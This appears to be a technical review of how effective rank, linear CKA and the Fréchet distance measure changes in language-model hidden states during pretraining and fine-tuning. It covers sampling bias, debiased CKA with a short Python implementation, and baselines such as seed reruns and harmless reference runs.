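Effective rank can rise and fall during training while the loss only falls. Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked it through the pretraining of two public families of language models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (NeurIPS 2025). They ran each checkpoint on 15,000 web texts and recorded the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each text. They then computed effective rank, which they call RankMe, from the eigenvalues of the hidden states' covariance matrix.

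The same three phases appeared in both families:

1. In the "warmup" phase, while the learning rate is still increasing, effective rank drops quickly as the hidden states collapse onto a few directions.
2. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, the cloud spreads into many more directions, and effective rank grows two- to threefold.
3. In the "compression-seeking" phase, variance concentrates along the dominant directions again and effective rank falls.

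The three phases also appeared in middle layers, and the pattern held when the number and length of texts varied. The larger OLMo-2 model went through further rounds of expansion and compression late in training, so the number of phases is not always three.

Li and colleagues connected the phases to what the Pythia models were learning. They compared each model's probabilities for answers to trivia questions with probabilities computed from a table of word sequences in the training data. In 72% of cases the table matched at most the last four tokens, so agreement between the two mostly reflects memorized short phrases. Agreement rose during the expansion, peaked near the end of that phase and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on the trivia questions rose mostly during the compression that followed. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose in both phases.

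Li and colleagues also reproduced the sequence in a very small linear network that sorts inputs into classes. The sequence appeared only when some classes were much more common than others, as some tokens are in text, and the hidden states had fewer dimensions than there were classes. The network first separates the common classes, and the cloud expands. It then has no spare dimensions for the rare classes, so it reuses existing directions. Under gradient descent, a direction's singular value changes at a rate proportional to its current size, so the dominant directions grow fastest and effective rank falls. When they removed either condition, the cloud only expanded until it levelled off.

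This mechanism is plausible, but the derivation assumes that learning from one input never affects the output for another, an assumption Li and colleagues call unrealistic. The link between the phases and abilities is also only a correlation. Within each Pythia model, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank across checkpoints was between −0.64 and −0.89. Almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate, so these results don't show that compression improves accuracy.

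One experiment does intervene on the hidden states. Li and colleagues removed principal directions and tested the models on SciQ:

| Model | Original | Top 10 directions removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

SciQ questions have four options, so guessing would score 0.25. The top ten directions alone are useless for this task, and removing them does almost no harm. The participation ratio isn't enough on its own, because it mainly reflects directions that these models don't need to answer science questions. Effective rank also reflects the tail, but it can't distinguish useful information from noise there.

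### Expansion and compression after pretraining

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check answers, such as the result of a maths problem, and rewards the correct ones.

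Li and colleagues measured effective rank in Tülu-3.1-8B, which its developers made from Llama-3.1-8B in three successive stages. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT, rose again during DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR.

They argue that expansion goes with a better fit to the new data and less robustness on other data. To test this, they fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations. Later checkpoints had higher effective rank and reached lower loss on Anthropic-HH, but higher loss on another set of conversations. Their win rate against models fine-tuned on that other set also fell, from 14% to 9%. However, later checkpoints differ in much more than effective rank, so longer pretraining could explain all of these results.

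After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more competition maths problems than the DPO model with 16 attempts per problem, but fewer with 256. RLVR had apparently made good answers more likely while ruling out some unusual ones that occasionally worked. A fall in effective rank fits this explanation, but effective rank computed from representations of web texts doesn't measure the variety of answers to maths problems.

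*SLPO* (2026) also found a fall in models that reason with a series of hidden states instead of written words. After reinforcement learning with rewards for correct outcomes, the effective rank of these series fell for every combination of model, dataset and method tested, while consecutive states became more different from one another. The agreement with Li and colleagues is suggestive at most, because their rows are different texts, whereas the rows in *SLPO* are successive steps of reasoning about one problem.

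The spectrum of a model's weights cannot replace the spectrum of its hidden states. *GRRR* (2026) compared the weight matrices of language models before and after 29 rounds of further training, with both supervised and reinforcement learning. The singular values hardly changed, even when the resulting models behaved differently. Training can rotate a weight matrix's singular vectors without changing its singular values, and this alone can change how much the matrix stretches a given cloud of hidden states.

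The tuning results come from a single sequence of training stages. Li and colleagues repeated their measurements on different subsets of the texts but had no second run of each stage with another seed. That matters because reruns can differ a lot. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026), on a measure based on sparse features, two reruns of the same fine-tuning recipe were more than half as far apart as either was from the base model. The three pretraining phases have better support because they recur across two model families and many sizes.

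### Repeated fine-tuning and later learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, report the opposite effect of supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in four supervised stages, on general instructions, maths, code and safety refusals. They then added a "refresh", a short return to general instructions. After each stage they measured hidden states on a fixed set of texts, and they also gave each checkpoint a small, fixed amount of training on a new task. The future score is the result on that task:

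| Stage | Effective rank ÷ width | CKA | Output entropy | Future score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.74 | 1.00 | 4.34 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 0.93 | 4.12 | 69.4 |
| Maths | 0.66 | 0.86 | 3.88 | 66.8 |
| Code | 0.63 | 0.80 | 3.74 | 64.9 |
| Safety refusals | 0.58 | 0.72 | 3.21 | 60.7 |
| Refresh | 0.64 | 0.78 | 3.67 | 65.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a collapse in dimensionality predicts poorer learning later. Most of their training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additional matrices. They argue that if successive stages change the hidden states along similar directions, those directions gain variance relative to the rest. Consistent with this, the overlap between the stages' LoRA updates rose from 0.24 to 0.51. In their simplified linear model, the number of examples needed to learn a future task that depends on a direction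 with variance $\sigma_v^2$ is proportional to $1/\sigma_v^2$, so a quarter of the variance means four times as many examples.

The argument is reasonable, but the table gives it weak support. The table covers a single sequence for one model, and effective rank falls at every stage over the first five rows, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of more training. Any gradual damage to the model would produce the same pattern.

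The refresh is weak evidence that the number of stages isn't the whole explanation, because effective rank and the future score both recover even though the refresh adds a stage. But the refresh also changed the training data from refusals back to general instructions. That could have made the new task easier to learn directly, with effective rank recovering as a side effect.

Other quantities in the table also track the future score about as well as effective rank does. Across the six rows, the future score correlates at 0.99 with effective rank, at 0.97 with CKA and at about 1.00 with output entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The average similarity between hidden states does equally well. With only six points, and all these quantities rising and falling together, the correlations can't identify which one matters. A better test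 would raise effective rank without changing the data. Liu and colleagues propose a penalty on similar hidden states that could do this, but their stage-by-stage table includes only the refresh.

The table also has no error bars and doesn't name the layer or the future task. The paper describes the score on the task just trained as rising monotonically, but it falls from 67.5 after maths to 66.9 after code. These scores come from different tasks, so whether they rise means little.

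The reported effective ranks, 58 to 74% of the width, are hard to reconcile with the one or two dominant components that *Model Internal Sleuthing* found in this model's middle layers. If two of the 1,536 directions hold half of the variance, effective rank is at most about 7% of the width, even if the other directions share the rest evenly. Raw hidden states from such a layer therefore could not produce the reported values. Liu and colleagues may have used another layer, removed the first tokens or normalised the vectors, and any of these choices could also affect the trend.

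### Whether the two studies conflict

The general claims do conflict. If supervised fine-tuning always expanded the cloud, the first stage in Liu and colleagues' sequence would have raised effective rank, and it lowered it from 0.74 to 0.71. That stage used general instructions, so narrow training data cannot be the whole reason. The measurements, however, differ in almost every respect:

| | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
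|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Supervised training | one broad mixture of instructions | four separate stages |
| Probe texts | 15,000 web texts | 12,000 prompts with fixed answers |
| Rows of the table | last token of each text | tokens from throughout each text |
| Layer | last | not stated for the table |

The choice of rows and texts could reverse the result even for a single pair of checkpoints. For example, fine-tuning might make a model represent answers very differently from prompts. In a table with tokens from both, this difference becomes a dominant direction and lowers effective rank. A table of final tokens from web pages contains neither, so this direction need not appear, and effective rank can rise if fine-tuning has spread out the hidden states of these final tokens.

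Researchers also interpret changes in effective rank in opposite ways. Li and colleagues associate expansion with worse performance on unfamiliar data, and compression during pretraining with better answers to trivia questions. Liu and colleagues treat compression as a warning sign. Neither a high nor a low effective rank is good in itself, so interpreting a change requires a separate test of the ability in question.

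A direct comparison would require no new training, because checkpoints from the Tülu-3 training stages are public. Running both sets of texts through the same checkpoints, and computing effective rank from the last tokens and from all tokens at both the last layer and a middle layer, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measurement. If effective rank still rose in every version, the remaining explanation would be a difference between the models or their training.

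## How many inputs are enough, and what counts as a difference

A probe set is only a sample of the texts a model could process, and a small sample biases all four measures. The participation ratio and effective rank usually come out too low. Linear CKA comes out too high, which can make unrelated models look similar. The Fréchet distance also comes out too high, which can make two samples of the same cloud look different. Even without this bias, two ordinary training runs differ, so the size of a difference means little until we know how much ordinary runs differ.

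### Why the participation ratio comes out low

Chun and colleagues worked out how far off the usual estimate is. For $n$ inputs and $q$ recorded neurons, it follows approximately

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{sample}}}\approx\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{q}+\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

Brain recordings sample the neurons as well as the inputs, but in a language model we can record every hidden dimension of a layer, so the $1/q$ term drops out. A true participation ratio of 50 is then estimated as about 33 with 100 inputs and 48 with 1,000.

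The Gram matrix shows where the $1/n$ comes from. The participation ratio is the squared sum of the diagonal of $K$ divided by the sum of all its squared entries. Suppose every row of the table has squared length $T$. Each of the $n$ diagonal entries compares an input with itself and equals $T$. The other $n(n-1)$ entries compare different inputs, and their squares average $T^2/\text{PR}$. This gives

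$$\text{PR}_{\text{sample}}\approx\frac{n^2T^2}{nT^2+n(n-1)T^2/\text{PR}}$$

and turning the fraction upside down gives almost exactly $1/n+1/\text{PR}$. Every input matches itself perfectly, and in a small table these perfect matches make up a large share of all comparisons.

If the rows differ in length, the effective number of inputs is smaller than $n$. When a tenth of the inputs hold nearly all the total squared length, 1,000 inputs give roughly the same bias as 100. This is another reason to remove huge token vectors first.

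Using the same number of inputs for both models makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't preserve the size of the difference. With 48 inputs, true values of 50 and 100 come out as about 24 and 32, so a doubling looks like a rise of a third.

Chun and colleagues correct the bias by averaging only over distinct inputs. Their denominator averages the squared inner products of different inputs, and their numerator averages the product of two different inputs' squared lengths. Centering adds terms with three and four distinct inputs, so the method needs at least four inputs. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates isn't itself unbiased. Subtracting $1/n$ from $1/\text{PR}$ roughly corrects a published value, so 33.3 from 100 inputs becomes 50.

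They tested the method on Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages and the 4,096-dimensional hidden state of each sentence's last token. They drew random subsets of the sentences 50 times and compared the results with those from the full set. Correcting for the sampled inputs worked as well as the full correction, while correcting only for neurons did no better than the usual estimate. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was much too low at every layer. It still showed dimensionality rising towards the middle layers and then falling, but it missed finer differences between layers that the corrected estimate showed.

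### Effective rank and the unseen tail

The distinct-input correction doesn't apply to effective rank, which depends on the logarithm of each direction's share of the variance. The bias can also be worse because effective rank is sensitive to the spectral tail, and you can't tell from a small sample how long that tail is.

The two earlier spectra, with half the variance in one direction and the rest spread over 100 or 1,000 others, have effective ranks of 20 and 63. A centered table of 100 inputs has at most 99 nonzero eigenvalues, however many directions the variance covers. For Gaussian clouds, the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of sampled covariance matrices, gives effective ranks of about 15 and 19 at this sample size. The second is now only about a quarter larger than the first, instead of three times as large. The participation ratio stays near its true value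 of about 4 for both clouds.

To check whether there are enough texts, one can recompute effective rank on random halves of them. If it is clearly lower on the halves than on the full set, the full set is probably too small as well.

### What unrelated models score on linear CKA

Shuffling the rows of one model's table destroys any connection between the two models' hidden states for individual inputs. Linear CKA still doesn't fall to zero. Its average over all possible shuffles is

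$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_X\,\text{PR}_Y}}{n-1}$$

where both participation ratios are the uncorrected ones from the sample. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, give this formula for the RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA, and credit it to a 1995 paper by Kazi-Aoual and colleagues.

The diagonals of the Gram matrices are again the main cause. A shuffle pairs the diagonal entries of $K$ with those of $L$ at random, so on average they add $\text{tr}\,K\,\text{tr}\,L/n$ to the numerator of linear CKA, where $\text{tr}\,K$ is the sum of the diagonal of $K$. Each row of a centered Gram matrix sums to zero, so the off-diagonal entries of $K$ sum to $-\text{tr}\,K$, and those of $L$ to $-\text{tr}\,L$. Pairing them at random adds $\text{tr}\,K\,\text{tr}\,L/(n(n-1))$ on average. The two parts sum to $\text{tr}\,K\,\text{tr}\,L/(n-1)$. Dividing by the Frobenius norms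 gives the formula, because $\text{tr}\,K/\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the square root of the participation ratio.

For the toy cloud, the chance level is $1.22/3$, or 0.41, so the score of 0.22 after swapping B and C is below chance. The formula also explains the scores in Keshari's ProcGen control, where a shuffled score of 0.040 with 512 rows corresponds to a participation ratio of about 20.

Combining the two formulas shows how many inputs a comparison needs. If both clouds have the same true participation ratio, the chance level is about $\text{PR}/(\text{PR}+n-1)$:

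| Inputs | Reading of a true participation ratio of 50 | Chance CKA, true PR 10 | Chance CKA, true PR 50 | Chance CKA, true PR 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 33 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.09 |

Two unrelated sets of random representations, each with 50 inputs and 1,000 dimensions of equal variance, have an estimated linear CKA of about 0.95. Gröger and colleagues prove that, even for models that share some structure, making the representations wider with a fixed number of inputs pushes the estimated CKA towards 1 whatever the true alignment.

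Models from two training runs usually have the same width, but the dimensionality of their representations can differ. With 1,000 inputs, the chance level of linear CKA rises from 0.05 to 0.17 when both models' true participation ratio rises from 50 to 200. The models could then seem to grow more similar only because their activations vary along more dimensions.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) demonstrated the bias with random numbers. A table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 dimensions was compared with unrelated tables that had between 10 and 250,000 dimensions. Ordinary CKA kept rising with the number of dimensions, from about 0.07 to 0.71 according to an approximation quoted in the paper.

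They then compared image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher with the correct pairing than with shuffled rows for brain scans (fMRI), and no higher for magnetic recordings (MEG). The scores rose from layer to layer even after shuffling, so a trend across layers can come entirely from changes in the chance level.

### Debiased CKA

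Debiased CKA removes the comparisons of inputs with themselves. We set the diagonal of the Gram matrix to zero, let $r_i$ be the sum of row $i$ of the result, and center it with a formula that allows for the missing diagonal:

$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{r_i+r_j}{n-2}+\frac{\sum_k r_k}{(n-1)(n-2)}\qquad(i\neq j)$$

The diagonal of $\tilde K$ stays at zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine similarity between $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, so it ranges from −1 to 1, and unrelated models score about 0.

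```python
def debiased_cka(X, Y):
    def center(Z):
        n = len(Z)
        Z = Z - Z.mean(axis=0)
        K = Z @ Z.T
        np.fill_diagonal(K, 0)
        r = K.sum(axis=0) / (n - 2)
        K = K - r[:, None] - r[None, :] + r.sum() / (n - 1)
        np.fill_diagonal(K, 0)
        return K
    K, L = center(X), center(Y)
    return (K * L).sum() / (np.linalg.norm(K) * np.linalg.norm(L))
```

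Josse and Holmes describe an earlier, simpler fix, a modified RV coefficient from 2009 that deletes the diagonal but doesn't center again. In a simulation that gradually increased the correlation between two tables, the ordinary coefficient rose only from 0.85 to 0.99, while the modified one rose from 0 to 1. Later work found that the modified version was still somewhat biased. Debiased CKA instead builds on an unbiased estimator by Song and colleagues, which, according to Armenta's *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), removes an upward bias of order $1/n$.

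Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA was about zero for random and shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly paired brain scans. It also showed a known pattern that ordinary CKA had obscured, in which early visual areas of the brain resemble early layers of the classifier and later areas resemble later layers.

If all centered rows have the same length, we can compute the debiased score from the ordinary one. With $c_X=\text{PR}_X/(n-1)$ and $c_Y=\text{PR}_Y/(n-1)$,

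$$\text{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{\text{CKA}-\sqrt{c_Xc_Y}}{\sqrt{(1-c_X)(1-c_Y)}}$$

The formula is exact for the toy cloud because all its rows have the same length. The swapped copy's debiased score is $(0.22-0.41)/(1-0.41)$, or −0.32. The formula is approximate for real hidden states, but it helps interpret published scores that are reported with the number of inputs and the participation ratios.

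Debiasing corrects a score's average but doesn't remove its random error, so scores from 50 inputs still vary a lot between samples. It also doesn't protect against token vectors with very large norms. Chun and Canatar (2025) point out in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that the usual corrections don't account for the bias from recording only some of the neurons. This bias matters for brain data and for anyone who stores a random subset of a model's hidden dimensions to save disk space.

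### The Fréchet distance between two samples of one cloud

If we run one model on two separate samples of $n$ texts from the same source, the true Fréchet distance is zero, but the measured distance is positive because the samples differ by chance. The difference between their averages makes the mean term about $2T/n$, where $T$ is now the cloud's total variance. The difference between their covariance matrices adds error through the covariance term. Neither term can be negative, so the two errors can't cancel.

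For a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in all $d$ dimensions, and many more inputs than dimensions, the covariance term is about $T(d+1)/(2n)$. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, that is 5% of the total variance $T$. The error is smaller when the spectrum is less even, but most of it can still come from the tail. For the spectrum with one eigenvalue of 50 and one hundred of 0.5, the tail directions cause more than 90% of the error in the covariance term. A low participation ratio therefore doesn't mean that a small sample is enough for the Fréchet distance.

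With fewer inputs than dimensions, the error in the Fréchet distance becomes very large. A sample of 100 inputs in 1,000 dimensions varies along at most 99 directions. A second sample from the same cloud varies along a different set of directions, most of them nearly perpendicular to the first, so the formula gives a large distance even though the true distance is zero. If the variance is equal in every direction, the measured distance is about 1.5 times the total variance. For comparison, two perpendicular clouds with the same centre and the same total variance would be twice that variance apart.

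Running both models on identical inputs removes most of this error, because the same sampling variation affects both sets of hidden states. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the distance is exactly zero with any number of inputs. If it added the same vector to every hidden state, the distance is exactly the squared length of that vector.

Other changes can still come out far too large. Suppose the base model's cloud has variance 1 in each of 1,000 dimensions, and fine-tuning adds independent random noise with variance 0.01 to every entry. The true Fréchet distance is only 0.025, although the average squared movement of a point is 10. These are approximate readings:

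| Inputs | Unchanged model, two different samples | Base and fine-tuned model, identical inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.025 |

With 100 inputs, the points are so sparse that turning one cloud into the other with the least squared movement means moving nearly every point to its own new position. The Fréchet distance then almost equals the average squared movement and no longer measures a change in the overall distribution.

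Comparisons work best with identical inputs and at least several times as many inputs as dimensions. When the number of inputs $n$ is much larger than the number of dimensions, the bias is roughly proportional to $1/n$, so doubling the distance computed on all the inputs and subtracting the distance computed on half of them cancels most of the bias. In the example, the distance is about 0.525 with 10,000 inputs and about 1.025 with 5,000, so the corrected distance is about 0.025. If there aren't enough texts, one can project both clouds onto a few dozen directions chosen on separate texts and compare the projections.

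### Shuffled rows and resampled texts

Once the estimates are sound, four baselines help to judge a difference. They become more demanding from top to bottom:

| Baseline | What changes | What a result beyond it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled rows | the pairing of inputs | the models share structure across the inputs |
| Resampled texts | the probe texts | the result doesn't depend on a few texts |
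| Other seeds | the random choices in training | the difference exceeds ordinary variation between runs |
| Harmless reference run | the content of the training | the difference goes beyond the effect of further training |

Shuffling is useful only for linear CKA, because the other three measures don't depend on the order of the inputs. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that score at least as high as the correct pairing. Josse and Holmes warn that one must shuffle the rows of the table, not the individual entries of its Gram matrix. If the rows are tokens, shuffling whole texts of equal length is better, because tokens from the same text resemble each other.

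The shuffled baseline is hard to interpret when the layers were chosen by searching for the most similar pair. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in research on whether vision and language models become more alike as they grow. Gröger and colleagues had adjusted each model pair's highest CKA over all layers for chance, and the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared. Shi and colleagues showed that the chance level of such a maximum grows with effective dimension. For the LLaMA-1 models, the adjustment changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend kept its sign when they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end. Choosing the layers before looking at the scores is therefore safer.

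Resampling shows how much a result depends on the particular texts. Each draw should consist of whole texts, the same ones for both models. The ordinary bootstrap, which draws texts with replacement, works badly here because repeated texts match each other perfectly. The score from a bootstrap sample of 1,000 texts is about as biased as the score from 500 different texts, and debiased CKA doesn't remove the extra matches. Random halves drawn without replacement avoid the repeats, and the spread of their scores around the full-sample score is a good estimate of that score's random error.

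### Variation between seeds

Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, provides a good example of a seed baseline. Parra trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and 768 hidden dimensions, with five seeds for each of five kinds of text: simple English stories, Python, C, assembly code, and machine code written out as text. Parra recorded the hidden states of the last token in each of 243 English sentences. Averaged over the last eight layers, linear CKA between models trained on the same kind of text with different seeds was 0.90 for stories, 0.86 for machine code, 0.81 for C, 0.71 for Python and 0.69 for assembly.

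Untrained models with different random weights scored 0.67 on the same sentences, so two Python models are hardly more similar than two untrained ones. The untrained score is partly a sampling effect, because the untrained models' participation ratio of 83 in the first layer and 62 in the last gives a chance level of 0.26 to 0.34. If Parra used the ordinary estimator, debiasing would lower the untrained score to about 0.50 to 0.56, but it would lower the story models' score only to 0.89. An untrained network is a useful extra baseline because it shows how much similarity comes from the architecture and the inputs alone.

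The scores between kinds of text are easier to interpret beside the scores within them. Suppose each model's Gram matrix, scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1, is the sum of a part that depends on the training text and an uncorrelated part that depends on the seed. Dividing the score between two kinds of text by the square root of the product of the two within-text scores then gives the similarity of the parts that depend on the text:

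| Pair | Within first | Within second | Between | Between, adjusted for seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and assembly | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Python and C | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Python and machine code | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

C and assembly models score 0.62 against each other, but assembly models from different runs score only 0.69, so most of the gap between C and assembly is ordinary variation between runs. The gap would look large if 0.62 were compared with the story models' 0.90 instead. Python and machine code differ far more than seeds do, though the cause is less certain because the models went through the Python data almost seven times and the machine code less than once.

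A high CKA score between seeds doesn't imply rich representations. The machine-code models scored 0.86, but their activations had a participation ratio of only two or three, so sharing a few broad patterns was enough to produce that score.

A seed baseline can also show that a small gap is no larger than the variation between runs. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small transformers trained to predict random walks on a grid, with different end points and obstacles. After the attention step, linear CKA between well-trained models for different versions of the task was 0.95 to 0.97, the same as between runs on one version. After the next feed-forward step, the score for one pair of versions fell from 0.82 to 0.43.

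The number of independent runs limits how strong the evidence can be. Five seeds give ten pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because they share the same five models. A simple permutation test compares the average score within conditions with the average score between them, then repeats this for every way of dividing the runs into two equal groups. Three runs per condition allow only ten divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. Four runs per condition allow 35 divisions and a smallest p-value of 0.03, and five allow 126 divisions and a smallest p-value of 0.008.

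### A harmless reference run

Models pretrained from different seeds are a poor baseline for measuring how much fine-tuning changes a model. A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base model, so even after a harmful change it may be closer to the base model than a model pretrained from another seed would be. The baseline should be a reference run that changes the model about as much as ordinary training would.

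*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) shows why the choice matters. Mutlu trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, starting both networks in each pair from identical weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence.

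In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. But linear CKA between them, averaged over two layers, was only 0.86, and they gave different answers on about 3% of test images. In a separate set of five pairs, CKA was 0.81 after 50,000 updates on the shared data. Simple classifiers fitted to the two networks' hidden states, using 500 examples per digit, were about equally accurate.

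Mutlu attributes the difference to the order of training, but reports no score for two networks trained in the same order. Networks with the same starting weights and batches would be identical and score 1, so a useful comparison would keep the order of the tasks and change only the order of examples within each task. If such pairs also scored 0.86, the order of the tasks would explain none of the difference. The experiment does show that networks with the same starting weights and similar accuracy can differ clearly in linear CKA.

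Mutlu replaced the network's activation function with one that keeps a small slope for negative inputs, and the difference after 50,000 updates shrank in all five pairs. A Wilcoxon test, which ranks the paired differences, gave a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs.

Two kinds of reference run are useful for fine-tuning. The first repeats the same training with another seed, because Chen and colleagues found that such reruns can differ a lot. The second starts from the same base model and keeps the method, learning rate and number of steps, but uses data that shouldn't affect the behaviour in question. For example, to find out whether training on medical advice changed a model unusually, one could train other copies of the base model on cooking recipes or travel guides of similar length.

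Several harmless runs are better than one because they show how much such runs vary. If there are 19 and the run under study is no different in kind from them, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the farthest from the base model.

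## When linear CKA and the Fréchet distance agree and disagree

Even with good baselines, linear CKA can stay near 1 while the Fréchet distance is far above its baseline, or the other way round. Making known changes to a single cloud shows what can cause each result.

### Known changes to one cloud

Take a cloud of 1,000 inputs in two dimensions, centred on the origin, with variances of 9 and 1 along its principal directions. It has the same proportions as the toy cloud, but the numbers are rounder. Here $m$ is a cloud's mean and PR its participation ratio:

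| Change | Linear CKA | Fréchet distance | Example | Distance in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a vector $v$ to every hidden state | 1 | $\lVert v\rVert^2$ | $v=(1,1)$ | 2 |
| Multiply every hidden state by $c$ | 1 | $(c-1)^2$ × mean squared length | $c=2$ | 10 |
| Rotate the cloud | 1 | usually above 0 | 90 degrees | 8 |
| Mirror the cloud along a principal direction, through its centre | 1 | 0 | long direction | 0 |
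| Reassign the inputs to the same points at random | chance level, $\text{PR}/(n-1)$ on average | 0 | CKA of about 0.001 | 0 |

Shifting one set of representations by a constant vector changes only the mean term of the Fréchet distance and has no effect on linear CKA, which centers the representations first. Linear CKA therefore does not detect the drift that *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* measures, which is a shift in the average hidden state.

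Scaling the hidden states by $c$ multiplies the Gram matrix by $c^2$, which cancels in the cosine, so linear CKA does not change. The mean moves from $m$ to $cm$, which adds $(c-1)^2\lVert m\rVert^2$ to the Fréchet distance, and each standard deviation $a$ becomes $ca$, which adds $(c-1)^2a^2$. The total is $(c-1)^2$ times the mean squared length of the hidden states, which equals $\lVert m\rVert^2$ plus the total variance.

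In the example, a 90-degree rotation swaps the standard deviations of 3 and 1, so each of the two directions adds $(3-1)^2=4$ to the covariance term, for a total of 8. A 10-degree rotation gives a total of 0.19. In a space with many unused dimensions, a rotation can move all the variance into new directions. The covariance term is then twice the total variance of one cloud, which is the maximum for two clouds with that variance. Linear CKA is still 1.

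Rotation-like changes also occur in training. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) tracked hidden states on fixed probe inputs while a network learned new tasks. Individual vectors drifted, but linear CKA between checkpoints indicated that much of the drift roughly preserved the similarities between inputs. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also uses linear CKA to distinguish rotations from other changes when the cosine similarity between a clean and a noise-trained model's hidden states falls. It treats a low CKA as definitive evidence that the relations between inputs have fundamentally changed, which is too strong because a single outlier can lower the score.

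Reassigning the inputs has the opposite effect to a rotation, because it changes the Gram matrix but not the covariance matrix.

Neither linear CKA nor the Fréchet distance can detect that one set of hidden states is a mirror image of the other along a principal direction. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) note in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that linear CKA equals 1 exactly when one centered table is a rotated or reflected copy of the other, up to a scale factor. The Fréchet distance is zero exactly when the means and covariances match. Such a mirror image meets both conditions. Mirroring the example cloud along its long direction moves the hidden states by an average squared distance of 36, and a later layer that uses this direction would receive the opposite sign. For a base model and its fine-tuned descendant, the average squared distance between paired hidden states does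 detect the change, so it is worth computing alongside the other two measures.

When linear CKA is near 1 but the Fréchet distance is large, a few more measurements usually show why. A large mean term in the Fréchet distance suggests that the representations have shifted, and different total variances suggest that their scale has changed. If the distance nearly vanishes after a Procrustes rotation, the representations have mostly rotated.

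### Opposite rankings

Some changes affect both measures, and the two can still disagree about which change is larger. Suppose three fine-tuned versions of the example model differ from the original in these ways:

| Change | Linear CKA | Fréchet distance | Distance with each covariance divided by its total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the long direction doubled | 0.997 | 9 | 0.024 |
| Spread of the short direction doubled | 0.953 | 1 | 0.070 |
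| Independent noise of variance 1 added to both directions | 0.888 | 0.20 | 0.010 |

Linear CKA ranks the noise as the largest change and the stretch along the long direction as the smallest. The Fréchet distance gives the reverse order.

The calculations for the two stretched clouds are short. The standard deviations are 3 and 1. Doubling the short one adds $(2-1)^2=1$ to the Fréchet distance, and doubling the long one adds $(6-3)^2=9$. For linear CKA, we need the squared entries of the cross-product matrix. With the short direction doubled, these come to

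$$\text{CKA}=\frac{9^2+2^2}{\sqrt{9^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{9^2+4^2}}=\frac{85}{89.2}=0.953$$

and with the long direction doubled,

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{18^2+1^2}{\sqrt{9^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{36^2+1^2}}=\frac{325}{326.1}=0.997$$

Linear CKA and the Fréchet distance disagree about stretching because only the Fréchet distance depends on the cloud's overall size. The long direction starts with 90% of the variance. Doubling its standard deviation raises that share to 97%, while doubling the short direction's standard deviation lowers it to 69%. Linear CKA depends on these proportions, whereas the Fréchet distance depends on absolute changes in standard deviation. If we divide each covariance matrix by its total variance, the Fréchet distance is also larger for stretching the short direction than for stretching the long one.

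That correction doesn't help with the noise, which still gives the smallest Fréchet distance. The noise moves each input's representation independently. This changes which inputs lie near each other but makes the cloud as a whole only slightly wider. Linear CKA falls because it compares the representations input by input.

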